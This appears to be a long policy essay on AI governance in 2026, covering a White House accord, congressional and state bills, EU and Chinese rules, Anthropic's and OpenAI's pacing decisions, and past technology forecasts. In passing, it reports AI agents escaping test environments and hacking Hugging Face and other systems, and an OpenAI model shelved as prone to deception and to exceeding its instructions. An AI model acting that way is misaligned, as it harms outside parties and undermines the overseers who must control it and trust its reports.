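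The name "super intelligence" could still cause legal problems. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. If Congress adopted a broad definition and later restricted the development of "super intelligence" because of the risk of extinction, a law meant for AI far beyond human ability might also cover spam filters. Its drafters could avoid this by specifying what the restricted systems can do, but the debate about the law would still be confusing.

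### Four layers of control

On the same day, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page of text with a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should make sure that models don't hack into systems.
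2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

On paper this is a sensible design. The fourth layer addresses a problem that had come up that day, when the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should also reach board members who don't run the company, and executives would find them harder to ignore.

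But a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. TechSpot points out that companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and needn't publish the findings. A company could therefore hire a lenient evaluator and still withhold a bad report. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

### How Sacks and Amodei read the accord

Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei signed the accord too, but told reporters it was only "a start".

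Sacks and Amodei can both find support in the text. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but they commit to the measures regardless. Sacks can point to that commitment and argue that if companies will do these things anyway, a law adds cost and delay. Amodei can point to the signatories' openness to laws and argue that companies that had already agreed to audits could hardly complain if a law required them.

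They had been arguing about this for at least a year. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic frightened people to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, considered this a convenient accusation for people who wanted faster development, and judged Clark and Amodei sincere. Even if they are sincere, Sacks may have a point, because a rule can protect big companies whatever its supporters believe. The smaller labs' complaints about the secret testing rules show that this worry is reasonable.

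On the narrower question of self-policing, Amodei's argument that it is not enough is the stronger one. The companies that signed had just spent a summer disclosing failures of their own controls, and if the *New York Times* is right, at least one of them had been warned. Self-policing might work better with outside auditors, but the public cannot tell whether it does if the audits stay private.

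### Three bills in Congress

Congress was under pressure before the accord. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described this as a rare case of cooperation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described separate talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, which OpenAI supported more than other companies did. But Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026), and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported little urgency in either Congress or the White House.

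The accord did not speed them up. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). Around the same time, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, though two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax office, passed the Senate (Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026)).

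*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had made by December 4. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares the proposals with the accord and the state laws.

| Measure | What developers would have to do | Status in December 2026 |
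|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Set up the four layers of control | Signed, but voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Meet similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
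| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Undergo evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Admit government evaluators and pay for harm that models unintentionally do to third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which makes sense only to someone who thinks they may grow dangerously fast. Yet most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. At the current pace measured by METR, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would have doubled five times by then, from a week's work today to more than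 half a year's. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher well before that date. A government needs time to hire evaluators, but anyone who supports the bill because they expect powerful AI soon should want at least part of it to start earlier.

Supporters of slower-acting rules can reply that a rushed regulator would be worse than no regulator. This is plausible for limits on capability growth, which nobody has tried to administer, but less convincing for incident reports, which California has required for almost a year.

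### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws mainly require developers to disclose information. New York's applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Companies would probably comply more to avoid bad publicity than to avoid the fine.

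Illinois goes further, with the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The accord's third layer includes much the same request, but Illinois will require the audits by law, starting only in 2028.

Judging by the attack on Hugging Face, the SAFE AI Act's liability rule and resident evaluators look more useful than the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release. The approval requirement would have applied too late, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. Incident reports would have told officials about the attack only afterwards, within three days in New York and 15 in California. Evaluators working inside OpenAI might have noticed the message board. Making companies pay for damage their models do to outsiders gives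 them a reason to build better test environments before anything goes wrong.

Governments can also use the courts. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If the state wins, other developers may face much of the pressure that a liability law would create, even without action by Congress.

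These laws don't depend on believing that superintelligence is imminent. Published safety plans and incident reports are useful even if AI takes decades to change the economy, and they cost a large company little. They also produce evidence that could justify stricter rules later, as Amodei had hoped.

### Europe tightened one set of rules and postponed another

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from particular uses of AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). A company with €500 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, roughly 15 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

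The other part of the Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. The ordinary-technology view supports this approach. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review (July 2026). Within a week of that change, Europe also gained powers over the most capable models.

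Legislators fixed the August start for the new powers in 2024, before von der Leyen forecast human-level AI, so the timing is not evidence that her forecast shifted Europe's attention to frontier dangers. The postponement has more to do with European worries about competitiveness and with technical standards that weren't ready. A belief in rapid progress may even have helped loosen the rules, if officials thought that European companies had to keep up.

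The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. Legislators didn't need a forecast of AI's progress to support it, because the harm was easy to understand and few of them wanted to defend the apps.

The European Commission may soon use its new powers over AI companies. Bloomberg reported on December 4, as relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, and that such tests count as research (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Act imposes heavy fines for released models but doesn't cover the kind of test in which the summer's most serious incident happened. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could close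 a similar gap in the United States, but it hasn't been passed.

### China's warnings and China's plans

In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet (LessWrong, November 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

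On November 3, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, November 2026). The essay is unlikely to have prompted this, because it appeared the same month and ministries don't start drafting laws in response to a magazine article. More likely, both reflect a concern that had been growing inside the party for some time. China has also kept its AI adoption targets, so its leaders evidently see no contradiction between warning about AI and spreading it as fast as possible.

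China's leaders also want to win the AI race, yet they are writing more rules, which weakens the argument that a country in a race must regulate lightly. Fear of a rival can also lead a government to restrict its companies, and some of China's rules directly help it compete. In October, the government proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, October 2026).

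The *Qiushi* essay also does not show that China would accept limits on its own frontier models. A government can use safety rules to control what citizens read and what companies build, and China's leaders have wanted that control for reasons that predate advanced AI. The text of the new law will be better evidence.

### Lobbying, elections and public opinion

Trump and his officials described AI as a race throughout 2025 and 2026, while their policy went from no testing to a draft with a 90-day review, then to a voluntary one-month review, and finally to the accord. Because they described AI as a race throughout, that view can't explain why the policy changed. Mythos's abilities probably account for the draft, and pressure from executives probably accounts for at least part of the retreat to a voluntary review. The accord followed a summer of incidents, and its clause about hacking seems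 to respond to them.

Talk of a race with China may explain why every step remained voluntary. Lobbying is an equally good explanation, and the two are hard to separate because lobbyists can use the race as an argument. When Trump said that the draft might make America lose its lead over China, he may have been giving his own view or repeating what Musk and Zuckerberg had told him.

Party control fits the pattern of AI regulation better than public opinion does. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of faster innovation, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. That majority predates the events of 2026 and has not led to a federal law. California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors and legislatures, while in Washington a Republican president opposed regulation.

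The Democrats' victory in the November midterms could therefore matter more than any change in expectations about AI. The victory can't explain the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was already promoting in August. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if Congress then passes it, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

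The break-in probably influenced what rules contain more than whether governments adopt them. California and New York had passed their laws before it, and Illinois's governor signed a bill in July that legislators must have written earlier. Since the break-in, hacking by AI agents has appeared in the accord, a state lawsuit and the Commission's plans.

### Do warnings and forecasts change people's minds?

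Real events follow each other too quickly for researchers to isolate the effect of language, so they use experiments. They give randomly chosen groups different texts about AI, ask them all the same questions, and compare the answers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but left their concern about present harms unchanged. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased software, though people can be concerned about a risk without supporting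 a law to address it.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang gave American adults forecasts that placed major advances in AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates did little to change support for policies such as worker retraining or a universal basic income. People may not have believed the forecasts, or they may already have had settled views on welfare. The policies concern jobs, so the result may not apply to safety tests or licences.

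Neither experiment directly tests the pattern in American policy, because that would require comparing race language with warnings of catastrophe while also varying the date. The effect on the general public might be small anyway. Since 80% already favour putting safety rules first, a warning can't add much support, though talk of a race with China could reduce it. The people whose views matter most here are a few hundred legislators and officials, who hear from lobbyists far more often than survey participants do.

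## Do AI labs act on their own predictions?

Legislators who hear predictions from AI labs have to judge whether the labs believe them. A company can predict superintelligence without spending anything, and the prediction may attract investors. Choices that lose money or let a rival catch up are better evidence of what a lab believes, because few companies would make them just for show. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such choices in the autumn of 2026, but the costs were small compared with what Anthropic alone has promised to spend on computing power.

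### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment (how well it does what people intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). No incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

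Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to safety and security work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It had already moved dozens in recent months. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which delayed some launches. Customers have lost little so far, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement.

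The cost of the delay can only be estimated roughly. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) put the company's quarterly revenue at $17 billion, or about $8 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can keep selling its current models, so it loses only the revenue the next one would have added. If that were 20%, the delay would cost about $1.6 billion, plus the business of any customers who leave for a better model elsewhere.

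The lost lead may matter more. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that was three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead.

One reader of that post wondered whether the delay was for show, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the company's plans, but it wouldn't explain why Anthropic moved so many people away from capability work. Amodei also says outside evaluators have begun working inside the company, and they would have a good chance of noticing a fake delay.

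### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous AI by only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic has delayed one large training run, but its researchers can keep doing smaller experiments, so they should have better methods by the time the run starts.

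In a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei concedes that this work will make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Amodei and Lifland may both be right. The next model could arrive a month late, while the more dangerous models after it arrive almost on time because the research they depend on never stopped.

Under its other new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This could achieve more than the pretraining delay, which happens only once, because the wait recurs with every such model and each one starts improving its successor a little later. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days.

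In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also put these waits into the AI Futures Project's model. The table compares their results with Lifland's.

| Measure | What it delays | By how much | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
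| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The waits delay progress so little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures assume that labs keep waiting throughout the period of rapid acceleration, while Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All six estimates also come from a single forecasting model, under which the speed-up METR found at Anthropic had looked very unlikely. The estimates are good enough to show that the delays are weeks or months rather than years.

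In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock, who cite this remark, estimate that Anthropic's own rule would provide about a tenth of a year.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach the point of no return and that nothing improves during the waits. The waits would still total only 84 days. He objects most to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same.

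### OpenAI's shelved model

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But it did badly in alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

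OpenAI gave up a major upgrade, but only briefly. It had launched GPT-6 Astra just weeks earlier and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had good reasons to hold the model back whatever it believed about superintelligence. Customers don't want an agent that misleads them about its work, and OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of a company's view of the future, because Anthropic postponed a model that didn't exist yet and so couldn't have failed a test.

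Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision and notes that it had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. He still thinks a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. No American law would have required a less careful lab to seek approval first.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a November 2 filing cited in the Fortune article. It had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November it raised another $81 billion in its initial public offering, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The two sums cover less than a quarter of the commitments, so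 most of the money has to come from future customers, lenders or investors.

At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need 13 years to earn $895 billion in revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% every quarter, as it did in the third, it would need less than two. Growth that fast probably can't last, but nobody would sign these contracts without expecting revenue to grow many times over.

The contracts are therefore strong evidence that Anthropic believes its commercial forecasts, but weaker evidence that it expects superintelligence. Its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so an executive who only expected AI tools to keep selling well might have signed many of the same contracts.

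Someone who was sure of superintelligence might have bought even more computing power. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Anthropic was underinvesting in it, given how soon Amodei expects his "country of geniuses".

One reason for a lab to limit its spending is that growth may come later than it predicts. Suppose a lab expects $400 billion of revenue in 2028 and commits $300 billion of it to computing power. If the growth comes a year late and revenue is only $200 billion, the lab is $100 billion short. Even a lab that fully believes its forecast should allow for a year's delay, so you can't tell exactly what it believes from its spending.

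Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a plan built on "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yet Amodei wrote a month later that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. These positions are compatible because he sees recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree and objects to its extreme form. But the business plan gives Anthropic an incentive to move towards the legal limit he wants.

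### Are the warnings advertising?

Anthropic's prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The filing has 90 pages on risks of all kinds (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are poor evidence of what the company believes, because securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, and one that leaves out a risk may face lawsuits later. The warnings did not deter investors. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and that they closed at $97.17 on the first day. Investors may have reasoned that their choice of shares wouldn't matter if humanity died out, or they may have thought the warning exaggerated.

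Some critics think the industry's whole way of talking about AI is a sales technique. The linguist Emily Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has served as a marketing term since the 1950s, when researchers used it to seek funding for a summer workshop. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna object that the term lumps together very different products, such as chatbots and software that screens job applicants, so that a success in one makes the others look more capable. They see predictions of doom as part of the same hype, because a company that warns its product might end the world is also claiming the product is extraordinarily powerful.

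Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), without accusing the labs of lying. They argue that researchers who say they are working towards AGI often mean different things by it, so the shared word hides disagreements about what is worth building. Such a vague goal also makes for bad science, they argue, because nobody can say what result would count as failure, and it makes choices about whose needs AI should serve look like technical matters. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen with more people involved.

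Their point about vagueness applies to forecasts. An executive who promises AGI by 2027 without defining the term can never clearly be wrong, and so risks very little. The criticism applies less to a forecast with a measurable threshold, such as Anthropic's claim about when AI doubles the pace of capability gains.

Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against the idea that AI companies use fear to sell AI. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, which was asking investors for $81 billion, mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tried to sound like a normal company. He also thinks that it played down how much it would pay for safety. The delay does not look like marketing either. Amodei announced it 11 days after the shares began trading, too late to raise their price in the sale, and telling customers that a better model will come later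 is unlikely to attract them.

Companies do pay for advertising, though, and a reputation for caution is valuable. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It also means that being careful helps Anthropic recruit good researchers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

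The delays suggest that the warnings are more than empty talk, but they are consistent with both sincere worry and long-term concern for the company's image. The difference matters to the public only when caution no longer benefits the company. A company that cares mainly about its image would delay a model by six weeks but not by two years, and no lab has yet delayed one for close to two years.

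### Why fear of AI can be a reason to hurry

Critics of the labs ask how anyone can believe AI might destroy the world and still build it as fast as possible. The usual answer is that someone else would build it anyway. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field.

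A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a numerical example of the argument. Suppose a careful lab thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI first, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If it stops and its rivals don't, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points by its own estimate. A lab that thinks its rivals are more dangerous has more reason to stay ahead.

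But others might follow. Let r be the probability that they do, and suppose that if everyone stops for long enough, the chance of a good outcome rises to 95%. Stopping is then the better choice when

0.95r + 0.60(1 − r) > 0.80

which requires r to be above 57%. A lab that considers its rivals unlikely to stop will keep going on these numbers, however worried it is.

Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) for considering a different kind of pause instead, in which a lab stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody joins in. If the pause failed, the lab would lose only part of its lead. If that loss lowered the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 78%, the lab should try the pause whenever r is above 12%. Anthropic's six-week delay resembles a very short version of such a pause, except that Amodei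 hasn't made restarting depend on what rivals do.

Irving was answering the essayist Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who had criticised activists for urging lab employees to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander supports a worldwide pause, but if that fails, he wants the more careful labs to get well ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds an economic argument. Monitoring and delays are expensive, and only a company that is well ahead and has some market power can afford them. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (An AI firm, Mechanize, sponsored Decker's post, though he says this didn't influence his views.)

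Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this careful plan is basically the same as that of people who openly want to dominate the world with AI. In both, the good side has to build dangerous AI first. His objection points to a weakness in the numbers above, since each lab supplies its own. If Anthropic and OpenAI each put the chance of success at 80% in their own hands and 60% in the other's, both will race, and at least one of them is wrong. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a careful leader leaves everyone, including itself, less time.

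Anthropic has less reason than most listed companies to blame its new shareholders for its choices. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Shareholders could make it harder to raise money for chips by selling, but they can't readily replace the founders for being too careful.

### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

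If no lab wants to slow down alone, the labs could agree to slow down together, but that could be illegal in the United States. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders reached an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

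The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products looks a lot like one to limit output. But the subscribers have to show that an agreement existed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that it isn't enough for competitors to have behaved alike. Several executives have said publicly that AI should slow down, but that may only mean they share a worry. Their companies also kept releasing models rapidly through September, which makes it harder to argue that they had agreed to stop.

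Good intentions would not help labs much if they had secretly agreed to delay their models for the sake of humanity. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. A court might reject the labs' defense for the same reason.

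Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let labs talk about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have reason to be wary, since an exemption for safety talks could also protect an agreement to keep prices high or exclude smaller labs.

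Antitrust law doesn't stop a lab from delaying its own models, and it generally protects companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The labs therefore face little legal risk in asking Congress to slow them all down, but they could violate antitrust law by agreeing on the terms among themselves before Congress acts.

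## What happened when governments bet on earlier technologies, or discounted them?

Governments have based spending and laws on technology forecasts before, and enough time has passed to judge some of those decisions. Japan bet on AI in the 1980s. The United States backed nuclear power from the 1950s, chose light rules for internet commerce in 1997, and spent about $100 billion to keep computers from failing on January 1, 2000.

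### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set out to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. The chairman of the project's main committee wrote that the machines' intelligence would be "greatly improved to match that of a human being" (quoted in Gaines, *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*).

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project cost ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) over about a decade, or around ¥450 per person in Japan, according to Ishikawa (1993) in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. MITI funded it in three stages, planning each in detail at the end of the one before and basing budgets on results, according to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*. By August 1984, officials had halved the funding for the second stage and cut back the work on vision, speech and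 translation, as Laws (1984) noted in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a summary of a *New York Times* article. The government was trying to reduce its deficit at the time, so the cuts didn't purely reflect officials' view of the research.

The engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project did build their machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models, one with 512 processors, and calls the system the fastest of its kind in the world. But the main software ran only on these special machines. According to Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994), a committee that MITI, the trade ministry, set up to assess the results rated them highly as research but thought computer companies could not sell them within a few years. MITI then paid for two more years of work, mainly to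 make the software run on ordinary computers.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics judged the Fifth Generation project by the wrong standard, because it aimed at basic research, not commercial success. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research consortia as a vehicle for basic research*, also credit it with spreading knowledge but doubt that it is a model for later projects. These arguments are a fair defence of the spending but not of the forecasts. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the research, told the *New York Times* in 1992 that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals" (article reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

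Other governments responded to Japan's project with programmes that together had about seven times its budget, although not all of the money went to AI. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes how the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum presented the project as a threat to the US economy. The programmes that followed were the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative ($1 billion), Britain's Alvey programme ($500 million) and Europe's ESPRIT ($1.5 billion).

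Some of the trouble was foreseeable. In 1983 the AI scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out that leading American researchers had made nearly the same claims in 1958. They had failed to deliver, and the US defence research agency cut their funding in the 1970s. It was much harder to foresee which approach would eventually work. The Fifth Generation relied on formal logic and expert knowledge, but AI's later revival came from machine learning, which needs vast amounts of data and computing power.

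Warren argues in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that fixed phases and promised hardware kept the researchers from changing direction. This is compatible with the stage-by-stage planning, because MITI could shrink the budget and drop goals at each stage but stayed with logic programming on special machines to the end.

### American nuclear power

In 1954, Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), predicted that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter". The American Academy of Arts and Sciences calls this perhaps the most notorious of many bad energy forecasts. The AEC and later the Energy Department also made numerical forecasts, which are easier to check.

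| When officials made the forecast | Target year | Forecast capacity (gigawatts) | Actual capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1960 | 2 | Less than 0.75 |
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 | About 52 |
| 1972 | 2000 | 825–1,500 | 98 |

Congress allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered money and research support to firms that built early ones, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for accidents. Manufacturers then sold some plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs, which made nuclear power look cheaper than it was. Orders boomed, and in the first nine and a half months of 1967 utilities planned 30 new plants totaling about 25 gigawatts, as Resources reported. The AEC kept raising its long-range projections.

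Nuclear power worked, and by 2000 it supplied about a fifth of American electricity, but it spread far less than planned. One Energy Department forecast was for 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity in 2000, about 12 times the actual figure. All the world's reactors had a capacity of 360 gigawatts a couple of years later (Bodanski 2004), less than a third of that forecast.

Slower growth in demand explains part of the error. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but by only about 2.7% a year between 1973 and 2000, so it doubled in those 27 years instead of growing sixfold. If the forecasters extrapolated the old trend, that alone made their figure three times too high. The remaining factor of four came from building fewer reactors for a given amount of electricity, as costs rose and public opposition grew after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

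Utilities cancelled more than 100 of the reactors they had ordered, some after construction had begun. In 1983 a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors it never finished.

Nobody in 1967 could have predicted how much demand would slow after the oil crisis of 1973. But the average plant that utilities planned that year had a capacity of about 830 megawatts, much larger than any commercial reactor then running in the United States, so the industry was ordering dozens of plants without knowing what one would cost to build and run. The AEC also had a warning from its own record. Time magazine reported that the agency had predicted two gigawatts by 1960 and later admitted that the country would be lucky to have 0.75. Its most cautious forecast in the table, from 1962, turned out too low. The huge errors came a decade later, after years of rapid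 growth in orders.

### Light rules for internet commerce

In July 1997, when few people had bought anything online, the White House published a framework for electronic commerce. Officials expected the internet to revolutionise retailing and thought online trade could reach "tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century".

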